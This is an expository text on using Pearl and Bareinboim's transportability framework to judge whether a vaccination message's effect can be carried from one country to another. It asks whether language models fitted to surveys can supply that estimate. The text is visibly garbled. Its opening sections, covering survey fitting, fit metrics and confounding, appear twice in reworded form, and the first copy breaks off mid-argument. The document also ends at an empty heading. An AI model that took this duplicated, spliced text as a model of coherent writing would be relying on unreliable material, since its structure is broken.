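# Transporting causal effects between countries with survey-fitted language models

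## Estimating an intervention's effect in a country where it has not been tested

A survey-fitted language model is a large language model prompted with, or further trained on, answers to a social survey so that it predicts how people of a given description respond. Political scientists and market researchers use such models as a cheap substitute for fieldwork. Some now also want to use them to estimate what would happen if a government sent a letter or ran a campaign. That estimate is a causal claim, and if the letter has only been sent in another country, researchers must also justify applying evidence from one population to another. This problem has long been discussed as external validity. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) formalizes it mathematically as transportability. The paper's conditions can be used to work out what a well-fitting model contributes to the estimate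 and what has to come from other sources.

Suppose a randomised trial in one country (the source country) showed that a health authority's message urging adults to get vaccinated before winter raised vaccination. A second country (the target country) has never used the message, and its ministry wants to know what effect it would have there before paying for a campaign. A language model fitted to the source country's social survey reproduces the survey answers almost perfectly. Someone therefore suggests describing ten thousand citizens of the target country to the model, telling it that half of them received the message, and comparing the predicted vaccination rates of the two halves.

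Trials of this sort exist. Before the 2022–2023 flu season, Denmark's NUDGE-FLU trial assigned more than 960,000 citizens aged 65 and older at random to usual care or to one of nine electronic letters. The letter about the vaccine's possible benefits for the heart raised uptake most, according to the 2025 review *Does influenza vaccination contribute to the prevention of cardiovascular events?*

A letter like that may not work elsewhere. In *Behavioral nudges in social media ads*, Çat, Chang and colleagues (2024) ran substantively identical Covid-19 vaccination ads in Brazil, Russia, South Africa, Taiwan, Turkey and the United States. The ads reached nearly 15 million people, and the researchers counted clicks through to each government's sign-up page. "Protect lives in your family" drew more clicks than a placebo ad in Taiwan and Turkey but had no detectable effect in the other four countries.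 An ad reporting that 87% of people had been vaccinated or planned to get vaccinated reduced clicks in Taiwan and had no detectable effect in the other five countries. The ministry therefore has good reason not to simply copy the message.

### How researchers fit a model to a survey

The older method needs no training. The researcher puts a persona, a short description of a respondent, in the prompt with a survey question and records the model's answer. *Out of One, Many* (2022) introduced this as "silicon sampling", using GPT-3 and first-person backstories. Later personas are more detailed. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, turns records from the World Values Survey into texts of about 60 words. One describes a 68-year-old Australian man who respects tradition and authority, generally trusts other people, belongs to a few local groups and is Roman Catholic. The model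 returns a single number on the question's answer scale.

Thousands of such answers form a simulated survey if each call behaves like a random draw from the answers that people of that description give, but often it doesn't. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly described a 70–30 split between two options but picked the same option in all 200 calls when it had to give one answer per call.

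Fine-tuning, meaning further training on the survey itself, goes at the distribution directly. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, write prompts such as one asking how someone from Andorra would answer a question about interest in politics, with options A to D. The real survey supplies the goal: 15% of Andorrans very interested, 29% somewhat, 28% not very, 28% not at all. The model gives each option letter a score zᵢ as the possible next piece of its output, and the researchers convert the scores into probabilities:

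p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training then adjusts the model to shrink the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real shares h(i) and the predicted ones:

Σᵢ h(i) · log( h(i) / p(i) )

This loss is zero when the two distributions match, and large when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people chose. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loss for groups within the United States, such as people living in the South. Its models came 32–46% closer to the human distributions than the best competing methods.

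Cao and colleagues also kept whole countries out of the training data, which is closer to the ministry's situation. For eight unseen African countries, on questions the model had trained on, fine-tuning raised one Llama model's similarity to the real answers from 0.650 to 0.881, where 1 is a perfect match. As a control, the researchers replaced the country's name in the prompt with that of another country chosen at random, and the fine-tuned model still scored 0.826. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from learning how people in general answer these questions, and much less from learning anything specific to Kenya or Nigeria.

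### What "it fits" means

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, separate three things that a simulated survey can get right: the overall distribution of answers, the relations between people's traits and their answers, and the answers of particular individuals. The usual measures are these:

- Accuracy is the share of simulated answers that exactly match the answer of the real person behind the persona.
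- Mean absolute error is the average gap between those two answers, in scale points.
- Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, is the least work it takes to turn the predicted distribution into the real one by moving probability along the answer scale, so a near miss costs less than a wild one.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the two distributions without regard to the order of the options.
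- The spread ratio divides the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the human answers; 1 is right, and 0 means that all simulated people answer alike.
- Individual correlation shows whether the simulated people who score high stand in for real people who score high.
- Structural agreement compares the trait–answer correlations in the simulated data with those in the human data.

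A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Ziaei's most accurate model matched 57.9% of answers but kept only half of the spread in human answers, and only 11% of it for Nigeria. Giving everyone the most common answer in their country would have matched 63.2%, with no spread. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated Europeans from real survey respondents. Gemini's answers correlated 0.59 with the estimated average answer for people with the same profile, but only 0.28 with the actual person's answer.

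Models can also get the relations between answers wrong. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) tested the usual method and a new one on countries absent from training. Both had the same small error on single questions, a divergence of 0.014. But on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent people's answers to related questions are, the usual method missed the human value by 0.493 on average and the new one by 0.028. In Choi and colleagues' study, two versions of one model were trained on the same 74 South Koreans and differed only in how they output an answer. One version got the direction of 6 out of 12 relations between traits and answers right, and the other got 11 right.

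Benchmarks help in interpreting such scores. On one test set, Suh and colleagues estimate a Wasserstein distance of about 0.031 between two samples of real people from the same group. A uniform guess is 0.178 from the truth, and their fine-tuned models were between 0.094 and 0.106 from it. The training sample is another benchmark. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, found that ordinary fine-tuning on a small sample came only slightly closer to the full survey than the sample's own percentages did (0.121 against 0.135 for one model).

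Every measure in the list compares one set of answers with another, and none compares people who got the message with the same people without it.

### Seeing who got the message versus sending it

Even if the descriptive fit were perfect, a problem unrelated to language models would remain. A survey records who happened to get the message and who happened to get vaccinated, but the ministry wants to know how sending the message would affect vaccination.

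An invented example shows how far the gap in a survey can be from the effect of an intervention. Half of the source country's adults are older and half younger. Before its trial, the authority sent the message only to people who had signed up for it, who made up 80% of the older group and 20% of the younger. Without the message, 60% of older people and 30% of younger people get vaccinated. The message raises the older group's rate to 70% and leaves the younger group's at 30%. In a survey that year, 62% of recipients would be vaccinated, against 36% of everyone else, a gap of 26 points. Sending the message to everybody rather than to nobody would raise vaccination from 45% to 50%, an effect of only 5 points. A model that reproduces the survey without error will reproduce the 26-point gap instead of this effect.

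Pearl's notation keeps the two quantities apart. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among people for whom X happens to equal x. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone sets X to x for the whole population, as an experimenter would. The average intervention effect is then

P(vaccinated | do(message)) − P(vaccinated | do(no message)) = 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05

and an asterisk, P\*, marks the same quantities in the target country. The ministry is after the starred version of this difference.

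Behind the notation stands a list of equations, one for each variable, that describe how its value comes about:

age = f₁(u₁)
message = f₂(age, u₂)
vaccinated = f₃(message, age, u₃)

The u's stand for everything the equations leave out. Applying do(message) means replacing the second equation with "message = sent" and leaving the others unchanged. A randomised trial does much the same thing physically, by assigning the message with a coin flip so that age no longer affects who gets it.

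A causal diagram represents these equations as arrows. Here, arrows run from age to the message, from age to vaccination, and from the message to vaccination. A missing arrow means that we assume no direct influence. Age affects both getting the message and getting vaccinated, and the association this creates between them, along the path message ← age → vaccination, is called confounding. Comparing people of the same age *blocks* that path. The difference is 10 points among older people and zero among younger people, which averages to the correct 5. This works only if the diagram is right. If worry about illness also leads people to sign up and to get vaccinated, a second path stays open.

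Holding more variables fixed can introduce bias. Suppose people call a vaccination hotline either because the message told them to or because they already worry about falling ill. The path message → call ← worry → vaccination is blocked because two arrows collide at the call, but looking only at callers opens it. Callers who got no message called because they were worried, so they are on average more worried than callers who got it, and the message will look less effective than it is. Under Pearl and Bareinboim's general rule, which covers both cases, a set of variables blocks a path if the path has an arrow leaving a variable in the set, or if arrows collide at a variable that is outside the set and has no descendants in it.

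If the survey had not recorded age, the data could not determine the message's effect. The figures 62% and 36% would be equally consistent with confounding and an effect of 5 points, or with no confounding and an effect of 26 points. Pearl and Bareinboim count an effect as identified only when any two models that satisfy the stated assumptions and produce the same data also give the same effect. Surveying more respondents or fitting the same two columns more closely would not show which effect is correct.

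I don't think deciding which simulated citizens get the message is enough to make the simulation an experiment, because the ministry's analyst is only setting a line in a prompt.

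## Estimating an intervention's effect in a country where it has not been tested

A survey-fitted language model is a large language model that researchers have prompted with, or trained further on, answers to a social survey, so that it predicts how people of a given description respond. Political scientists and market researchers use such models as a cheap substitute for fieldwork. Some now also want to use them to estimate what would happen if a government sent a letter or ran a campaign. That estimate is a causal claim, and if the letter has only been sent in another country, the claim must also hold for a different population. Researchers have long studied this problem as external validity. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, gave it a mathematical form, which they call transportability. Their conditions can be used to work out what a well-fitting model contributes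 to the estimate and what must come from other sources.

Suppose a randomised trial in one country (the source country) showed that a health authority's message urging adults to get vaccinated before winter raised vaccination. A second country (the target country) has never used the message, and its ministry wants to know what effect it would have there before paying for a campaign. A language model fitted to the source country's social survey reproduces the survey answers almost perfectly, so someone suggests using it to estimate the effect. The ministry would describe ten thousand citizens of the target country to the model, tell it that half of them received the message, and compare the predicted vaccination rates of the two halves.

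Trials of this sort exist. Before the 2022–2023 flu season, Denmark's NUDGE-FLU trial assigned more than 960,000 citizens aged 65 and older at random to usual care or to one of nine electronic letters. The letter about the vaccine's possible benefits for the heart raised uptake most, according to a 2025 review, *Does influenza vaccination contribute to the prevention of cardiovascular events?*

A letter like that may not work elsewhere. In *Behavioral nudges in social media ads*, Çat, Chang and colleagues (2024) ran substantively identical Covid-19 vaccination ads in Brazil, Russia, South Africa, Taiwan, Turkey and the United States. The ads reached nearly 15 million people, and the researchers counted clicks through to each government's sign-up page. "Protect lives in your family" drew more clicks than a placebo ad in Taiwan and Turkey but had no detectable effect in the other four countries.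 An ad reporting that 87% of people had already had the vaccine or planned to get it lowered clicks in Taiwan and had no detectable effect elsewhere. The ministry therefore has good reason not to assume that a message that worked in one country will work in its own.

### How researchers fit a model to a survey

The older method needs no training. The researcher writes a short description of a respondent, called a persona, puts it in the prompt with a survey question, and records the model's answer. *Out of One, Many* (2022) introduced this as "silicon sampling", using first-person backstories and the model GPT-3. Later personas are more detailed. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, turns records from the World Values Survey into texts of about 60 words. One describes a 68-year-old Australian man who respects tradition and authority, generally trusts other people, belongs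 to a few local groups and is Roman Catholic. The model returns a single number on the question's answer scale.

Thousands of such answers form a simulated survey only if each call behaves like a random draw from the answers that people of that description give, and often it doesn't. In an example from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model correctly described a 70–30 split between two options but picked the same option in all 200 calls when asked for one answer per call.

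Fine-tuning, meaning further training on the survey itself, goes at the distribution directly. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, write prompts such as one asking how someone from Andorra would answer a question about interest in politics, with options A to D. The real survey supplies the goal: 15% of Andorrans very interested, 29% somewhat, 28% not very, 28% not at all. The model gives each option letter a score zᵢ as the possible next piece of its output, and the researchers convert the scores into probabilities:

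p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training then adjusts the model to shrink the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real shares h(i) and the predicted ones:

Σᵢ h(i) · log( h(i) / p(i) )

This loss is zero when the two distributions match, and large when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people chose. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, use the same loss for groups within the United States, such as people living in the South. Their models came 32–46% closer to the human distributions than the best competing methods.

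Cao and colleagues also kept whole countries out of the training data, which is closer to the ministry's situation. For eight unseen African countries, on questions the model had trained on, fine-tuning raised one Llama model's similarity to the real answers from 0.650 to 0.881, where 1 is a perfect match. As a control, the researchers replaced the country's name in the prompt with another chosen at random, and the fine-tuned model still scored 0.826. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from learning how people in general answer these questions, rather than anything specific to Kenya or Nigeria.

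### What "it fits" means

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, separate three things that a simulated survey can get right: the overall distribution of answers, the relations between people's traits and their answers, and the answers of particular individuals. The usual measures are these:

- Accuracy is the share of simulated answers that exactly match the answer of the real person behind the persona.
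- Mean absolute error is the average gap between those two answers, in scale points.
- Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, is the least work it takes to turn the predicted distribution into the real one by moving probability along the answer scale, so a near miss costs less than a wild one.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the two distributions without regard to the order of the options.
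- The spread ratio divides the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the human answers; 1 is right, and 0 means that all simulated people answer alike.
- Individual correlation shows whether the simulated people who score high stand in for real people who score high.
- Structural agreement compares the trait–answer correlations in the simulated data with those in the human data.

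A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Ziaei's most accurate model matched 57.9% of answers but kept only half of the spread in human answers, and only 11% for Nigeria. Giving everyone the most common answer in their country would have matched 63.2%, with no spread. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) built 14,000 simulated Europeans from real survey respondents. Gemini's answers correlated 0.59 with the estimated average answer for people with the same profile, but only 0.28 with the actual person's answer.

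A model can also get the relations between answers wrong, even when its error on single questions is small. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, tested two methods on countries absent from training. Both had the same small error on single questions, a divergence of 0.014. But on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly people's answers to related questions correlate, the usual method missed the human value by 0.493 on average and the new one by 0.028. In the study by Choi and colleagues, two versions of one model were trained on the same 74 South Koreans and differed only in how they output an answer. One version got the direction of 6 out of 12 trait–answer relations right, and the other got 11 right.

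Such scores are easier to interpret alongside benchmarks. On one test set, Suh and colleagues estimate that two samples of real people from the same group differ by a Wasserstein distance of about 0.031, while a uniform guess lies 0.178 from the truth. Their fine-tuned models scored between 0.094 and 0.106. The training sample's own percentages are another benchmark. In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning on a small sample came only a little closer to the full survey than those percentages did (0.121 against 0.135 for one model).

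Every measure in the list compares one set of answers with another, but none compares people who got the message with similar people who did not.

### Seeing who got the message versus sending it

Even if the descriptive fit were perfect, a problem unrelated to language models would remain. A survey records who happened to get the message and who happened to get vaccinated, but the ministry wants to know how sending the message would affect vaccination.

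Some invented figures show how much the gap in a survey can differ from the effect of an intervention. Half of the source country's adults are older and half are younger. Before its trial, the authority sent the message only to people who had signed up for it, who made up 80% of the older group and 20% of the younger. Without the message, 60% of older people and 30% of younger people get vaccinated. The message raises the older group's rate to 70% and leaves the younger group's at 30%. A survey that year would find that 62% of recipients got vaccinated, against 36% of everyone else, a gap of 26 points. Sending the message to everybody rather than to nobody would raise vaccination from 45% to 50%, an effect of 5 points. A model that reproduces the survey without error will reproduce the 26-point gap rather than the 5-point effect.

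Pearl's notation keeps the two quantities apart. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among people for whom X happens to equal x. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone sets X to x for the whole population, as an experimenter would. The average intervention effect is then

P(vaccinated | do(message)) − P(vaccinated | do(no message)) = 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05

and an asterisk, P\*, marks the same quantities in the target country. The ministry is after the starred version of this difference.

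Behind the notation stands a list of equations, one for each variable, that describe how its value comes about:

age = f₁(u₁)

message = f₂(age, u₂)

vaccinated = f₃(message, age, u₃)

The u's stand for everything the equations leave out. Applying do(message) means replacing the second equation with "message = sent" and leaving the others alone. A randomised trial does much the same thing in the real world, because a coin flip decides who gets the message and age no longer affects it.

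A causal diagram draws these equations as arrows. Here, arrows run from age to the message, from age to vaccination, and from the message to vaccination. Leaving out an arrow means assuming there is no direct influence. Age affects both who gets the message and who gets vaccinated, and the association this creates between them, along the path message ← age → vaccination, is called confounding. Comparing people of the same age *blocks* that path. The difference in vaccination is then 10 points among older people and zero among younger people, which averages to the correct 5. This works only if the diagram is right. If worry about illness also leads people both to sign up and to get vaccinated, comparing people of the same age leaves a second path open.

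Holding another variable fixed can bias an estimate. For example, people might call a vaccination hotline either because the message told them to or because they already worry about falling ill. Two arrows collide at the call, so the path message → call ← worry → vaccination carries no association. Looking only at callers opens the path. Callers who got no message must have had another reason to call, so they are more worried on average than callers who got it, and the message will look less effective than it is. Under the general rule in Pearl and Bareinboim, which covers both cases, a set of variables blocks a path if the path has an arrow leaving a variable in the set, or if arrows collide at a variable that is outside the set and has no descendants in it.

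If the survey had not recorded age, the data could not determine the effect. The figures 62% and 36% would be equally consistent with a 5-point effect with confounding and a 26-point effect without it. Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect identified only when any two models that satisfy the stated assumptions and produce the same data also give the same effect. Surveying more people or fitting the same two columns more closely would not resolve the ambiguity.

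A simulated experiment can be confounded even though the ministry's analyst decides which simulated citizens get the message. The analyst assigns the message by changing the prompt, and a prompt that mentions a health message may lead the model to fill in a different sort of person, perhaps older or more careful about health, than a prompt without it. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) lists this drift in unspecified variables among the limits of simulated experiments. The 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues uses simulated answers about past spending to choose a selling price, but similarly cautions that the exercise is not evidence of how demand would react to a price change.

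### From threats to licensing assumptions

Researchers have long warned about carrying results from one place to another. In 1963 Campbell and Stanley asked how far an experimental effect extends to other populations, settings, treatments and measurements. The literature that followed consists largely of "threats", which Pearl and Bareinboim's *External Validity and Transportability* (2011) described as "verbal narratives of what can go wrong". In vaccination research, a 2021 systematic review, *Nudging toward vaccination*, advises against transferring nudges unchanged to drastically different settings. A 2024 comment on the Danish trials, *Know Thy Patient, Know Thy Nudge*, points out that Denmark offers the flu vaccine free and sends its letters by default, whereas a large American trial at Walmart included only people who had already opted in to messages. These cautions are sensible, but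 the ministry can't tell from them how large a difference is too large, which differences it may ignore, or which it can correct for.

Between 2011 and 2014, researchers began to ask what would have to be true for the transfer to be legitimate, rather than only what threatens it. Pearl and Bareinboim call the answers licensing assumptions. They argue that few researchers had looked for them because citing a threat seems prudent, while stating an assumption looks like endorsing it. The more explicit the assumption, the more easily critics think of cases where it fails. Threats can also be described in plain English, whereas licensing assumptions need a formal language for saying how two populations differ, which causal diagrams supplied.

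The analyst marks on a causal diagram each mechanism that may differ between the two countries, then derives either a formula for the effect in the target country or a proof that no such formula exists. For example, the effect of sending a health message to everybody is the same in both countries if they differ only in who normally signs up for messages, but it may differ if only one of them charges for the vaccine. The analyst must already know which mechanisms the two countries share, and Pearl and Bareinboim concede that knowing this is more demanding than drawing a diagram for one population.

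### What the ministry has to find out

The plan to query a model mixes up four questions that need different evidence.

*Is the effect known in the source country?* In the invented example, the trial gives an effect of 5 points overall or, more usefully, 10 points for older people and none for younger people. The survey's figure of 26 cannot be used as the effect. Even a large field experiment can leave doubts about the effect. Çat and colleagues acknowledge that questions remain about their study's internal validity because Meta does not fully disclose how it assigns ads to users. They also measured clicks, not vaccinations.

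Similar people may respond differently in the two countries. A 70-year-old in the target country may trust the health authority less, or may have already heard the same appeal many times. Çat and colleagues suspect that something like this repeated exposure made an ad backfire in Taiwan, where a long government campaign had preceded it. They could not confirm this because their six countries differed in too many other ways.

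The average effect depends on who lives in the target country. If only 20% of its adults are older, and both age groups respond as they do in the source country, the message adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 points there instead of 5. A census or a decent survey can provide the 20% figure.

A model that predicts people's answers accurately does not necessarily estimate the effects of interventions accurately. In data from 62 countries, Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found a correlation of only 0.10 between a model's errors on the two tasks.

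## Drawing how the two countries differ and deriving what can be transferred

Whether the source country's trial is useful to the ministry depends on where the two countries differ, a question that does not yet involve the language model. The analyst marks those differences on a causal diagram, and Pearl and Bareinboim call the result a selection diagram.

They construct it from two lists of equations, one per country, that have the same variables and the same arrows. Write fᵢ for the equation that produces the variable Vᵢ in the source country and Uᵢ for the background factors that feed into it, with asterisks for the target country's versions. The selection diagram then contains

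- every arrow of the shared causal diagram, and
- an extra arrow Sᵢ → Vᵢ wherever there might be a discrepancy, meaning that fᵢ ≠ fᵢ\* or P(Uᵢ) ≠ P\*(Uᵢ).

The S's are selection nodes, which the authors draw as squares. Together they work like a switch: setting S to s\* turns the source country into the target country, so by definition

P\*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s\*)

One diagram now represents both countries, so the analyst can treat S like any other variable and check whether a path from it to the outcome is open or blocked.

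A square means only that a mechanism might differ between the two countries, so the analyst assumes more by leaving a square out than by drawing one. Leaving it out asserts that the mechanism is the same in both countries. For example, if no square points at vaccination, the analyst is assuming that two people of the same age who both got the message are equally likely to get vaccinated whichever country they live in, even though the clinics, prices and past campaigns may all be different.

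A cautious analyst might put a square on every variable, which is always safe but makes the trial worthless to the ministry. Pearl and Bareinboim note that the only way to learn the effect is then to work it out from scratch in the target country. Every transfer therefore depends on someone's decision to leave some squares out.

If an unmeasured factor influences two variables and is distributed differently in the two countries, both variables need a square, as *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) points out. For example, poverty might make people less likely to trust the health authority and less able to reach a clinic. If the target country is poorer and nobody has measured poverty, a square on trust alone leaves out the difference in people's ability to reach a clinic.

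### What "transportable" means

The analyst has observational data from the source country (P), experimental results from the source country (I), and observational data from the target country (P\*). Pearl and Bareinboim call the effect in the target country, P\*(y | do(x)), transportable if it can be uniquely computed from P, I and P\* in any model that induces the selection diagram. This extends the earlier idea of an identified effect to two populations. The equation used to compute the effect is called a transport formula.

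To find one, the analyst uses the do-calculus, three rules that Pearl published in 1995 for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). Informally:

- Rule 1 lets the analyst add or drop an observation that carries no further information about the outcome.
- Rule 2 lets the analyst swap doing for seeing, replacing do(z) with z, when no confounding path is open.
- Rule 3 lets the analyst add or drop an action that has no way of affecting the outcome.

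In each case, the diagram decides whether the rule applies, through the same test of blocked paths as before.

In a single population, the aim is usually to remove every do, but with two populations it is to ensure that no term contains both do and S. The source trial can supply terms that contain do but no S, and a survey in the target country can supply terms that contain S but no do. A term with both would require an experiment in the target country, which the ministry does not have.

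### Three variables that look alike in the data

Pearl and Bareinboim motivate this approach with the example of a trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to use in New York. A measured variable Z is distributed differently in the two cities, and how to handle that difference depends on what Z is.

**Age.** New Yorkers are older on average, and age changes how people respond to the treatment. The square points at age and nowhere else. The derivation takes four lines:

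P\*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s\*)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s\*) · P(z | do(x), s\*)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s\*) · P(z | s\*)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

The second line splits the population by age. The third drops do(x) from the last factor, since no treatment changes anyone's age. The fourth drops s\* from the first factor, since among people of the same age nothing connects the square to the outcome. The result is the age-specific results from Los Angeles, weighted by New York's ages. The ministry used this formula in the age example when it calculated 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. Demographers have used the same weighting, called standardization, for about a century, and the derivation adds a statement of when it is right.

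**Language skill.** Now suppose that nobody recorded age, and Z is how well people speak the language. Skill is correlated with age, which affects both the treatment and the outcome, but skill itself affects neither. Having data on skill does not by itself justify reweighting by it.

Some invented figures show what goes wrong. As before, the message adds 10 points among older people and nothing among younger people, and half of the source country's adults are older. In that country, 20% of the older group and 80% of the younger group are highly skilled. The effect in the trial is therefore 2 points among highly skilled people, a fifth of whom are older, and 8 points among the rest. In the target country, 70% of adults are highly skilled instead of 50%, so reweighting gives 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8 points.

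That figure is wrong under either of two obvious explanations for the 70%. Perhaps the target country has the same age mix and simply taught its older generation better, so that 60% of them are highly skilled. Then the true effect is still 5 points, and the correct formula is to copy the source result:

P\*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

Or perhaps skill depends on age just as it does in the source country, and only one adult in six in the target country is older. Then the true effect is about 1.7 points. Reweighting by age would recover it, but nobody recorded age. We can't tell from the share of skilled people which explanation holds, which is why Pearl and Bareinboim insist that transportability is a causal notion rather than a statistical one.

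The skill-specific effects don't carry over either. Among people with skill level z, the target effect depends on

P\*(y | do(x), z) = Σ_age P(y | do(x), age) · P\*(age | z)

and the last factor changes whenever the link between age and skill does. A highly skilled person in the target country may belong to a different generation from a highly skilled person in the source country. This is worth remembering with survey data, because many of the attitudes that surveys record could be stand-ins for something else in just this way.

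**A step on the way to the outcome.** In the third example, Z comes after the treatment. Pearl and Bareinboim have in mind a biological marker such as cholesterol, through which a drug does part of its work. For the ministry, Z might be whether a person opens the letter. The square points at Z because people in the two countries differ in how readily they open official mail. The formula becomes

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z | x)

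The weights are now P\*(z | x), the share of openers among people who got the letter, instead of the share in the whole population, because getting a letter affects whether someone opens it but doesn't affect their age. Strictly, the weight should be P\*(z | do(x)), and the analyst may replace it with the observed P\*(z | x) only if nothing confounds getting the letter with opening it.

Suppose half of recipients in the source country open the letter, 60% of openers get vaccinated, and 40% of everyone else does. The letter raises vaccination from 40% to 50%. If only a fifth of recipients in the target country would open it, the letter would raise vaccination there from 40% to 44%, assuming that people who open their mail aren't already keener on vaccines than people who don't.

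The ministry can't yet use this formula, because P\*(z | x) describes people in the target country who received the letter, and nobody there has received it. A small pilot could provide the missing data. Pearl and Bareinboim mention in a footnote that investigators can often run a second randomised experiment to measure P\*(z | do(x)) directly, which also removes the need to assume that X and Z are unconfounded. The ministry would send letters to a few thousand randomly chosen people and count how many open them, which it could do within days, without waiting for a vaccination season to end.

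### Testing whether reweighting is legitimate

The age example worked because holding age fixed cut off the square from the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim turn this into a general test. A set of variables T is S-admissible if

(Y ⊥ S | T, X) in the diagram without arrows into X

where ⊥ means "is independent of". In practice, the analyst erases every arrow that points into the treatment, as randomisation does, then holds the treatment and T fixed, and checks that every path from every square to the outcome is blocked. If some S-admissible set consists of variables that exist before the treatment and that both countries have measured, then the reweighting formula is valid with those variables as Z.

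The test shows why holding language skill fixed doesn't help. When the square points at skill, the only path from S to the outcome is S → skill ← age → vaccination. Two arrows meet at skill, so the path is blocked unless the analyst holds skill fixed, and the empty set is S-admissible. Holding skill fixed opens the path and introduces an error. When the square points at the unmeasured age variable instead, the path S → age → vaccination is open, and holding skill fixed doesn't close it.

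The ministry's problem might look like this. The source trial finds that the message adds 12 percentage points to vaccination among people who trust the health authority and 2 points among the rest. In the source country, 70% of adults trust the authority. In the target country, 30% do. The diagram has arrows from trust and from the message to vaccination, and a single square pointing at trust. Holding trust fixed blocks the path S → trust → vaccination, so trust is S-admissible, and the average effects are

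source: 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 2 = 9.0 points

target: 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2 = 5.0 points

The campaign would bring 50,000 extra vaccinations per million adults, while a ministry that copied the source country's result would budget for 90,000. The calculation needs only the 30% figure, not an experiment in the target country.

The 5.0 depends on two things the diagram leaves out. There is no square on vaccination, so people who trust the authority must respond alike in both countries, and so must people who don't. There is also no hidden common cause of trust and vaccination, which is easier to overlook. Suppose good experiences with a family doctor make people both more trusting and more willing to get vaccinated, and the survey didn't ask about them. The diagram then contains the path S → trust ← experience → vaccination, and holding trust fixed opens it. In a country where few people trust the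 authority, those who do are an unusual group, perhaps mostly people with an excellent doctor, so there is no reason to expect the same 12 points from them as from the trusting majority elsewhere.

Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019) make the same point with a real programme in *Causal Inference and Data-Fusion in Econometrics*. An experiment in the Indian cities of Mumbai and Vadodara gave schools an extra teacher to tutor children who had fallen behind. Its effect on maths scores was similar in both cities, but its effect on language scores was weaker in Mumbai. The experimenters attributed this to better initial reading skills there, since families were wealthier on average and schools better equipped. If family income is the only relevant difference, an analyst could estimate the effect in Mumbai without a trial there by reweighting the Vadodara results to match Mumbai's incomes. The transfer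 becomes impossible if the diagram also includes one unobserved common cause of income and achievement, and parents' education seems an obvious candidate.

The example also shows that a selection diagram is specific to one outcome. For the same programme, children and two cities, the maths result carried over almost unchanged but the language result did not.

Researchers who use the potential-outcomes framework, which defines effects by what would happen to each person with and without treatment, make much the same assumptions under other names. *Decision-analytical models as causal models* (2026) lists three. Conditional exchangeability means that, given the same intervention and the same measured characteristics, outcomes have the same distribution in the source and the target. Overlap means that every subgroup in the target also appears in the source. The third assumption is that delivery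 and measurement are equivalent in both settings. Overlap constrains the ministry because a trial like the Danish one, which enrolled only people aged 65 and older, supplies no effect to put into the formula for anyone younger.

Hünermund and Bareinboim argue that exchangeability is hard to judge when it is simply stated, and that a diagram at least shows what could violate it. Most people would more readily accept that "outcomes are comparable given trust" than that trust and vaccination have no unmeasured common cause, though here it makes little sense to accept the first without the second. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) tries to find S-admissible sets without a known diagram, using a Bayesian approach.

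### When no adjustment is needed

Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect directly transportable if it is the same in both populations, so the analyst can copy it. The 12-point effect among people who trust the authority is directly transportable if trust is S-admissible, although the average effect is not.

The S-admissibility test also shows why a difference in who normally signs up for messages never prevents copying the effect. The square for this difference points at the message, and the test begins by erasing all arrows into the treatment. That removes the square's only connection to the outcome, so the analyst can ignore it. Sign-up habits didn't affect the trial's result because the message was assigned by coin flip, and they won't affect the result of a campaign that reaches everybody. Cinelli and Bareinboim (2019), in *Generalizability in Causal Inference*, conclude that differences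 in what modifies a treatment's effect matter for transport, while differences in who tends to receive it don't. Sign-up habits would matter if the ministry only *offered* the message, because the effect of an offer depends on who accepts it.

An effect is trivially transportable when the target country's own observational data already identify it. The simplest diagram is X → Y ← S, with no hidden common cause of treatment and outcome. The square on Y means that the source trial can't be relied on for the target country, but the analyst doesn't need it, because P\*(y | do(x)) equals P\*(y | x), the outcome among people in the target country who received the treatment.

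Nobody in the target country has received the message, so the current vaccination rate is the rate under do(no message). The ministry also needs the rate under do(message), which it cannot observe until somebody there receives the message.

### When no formula exists

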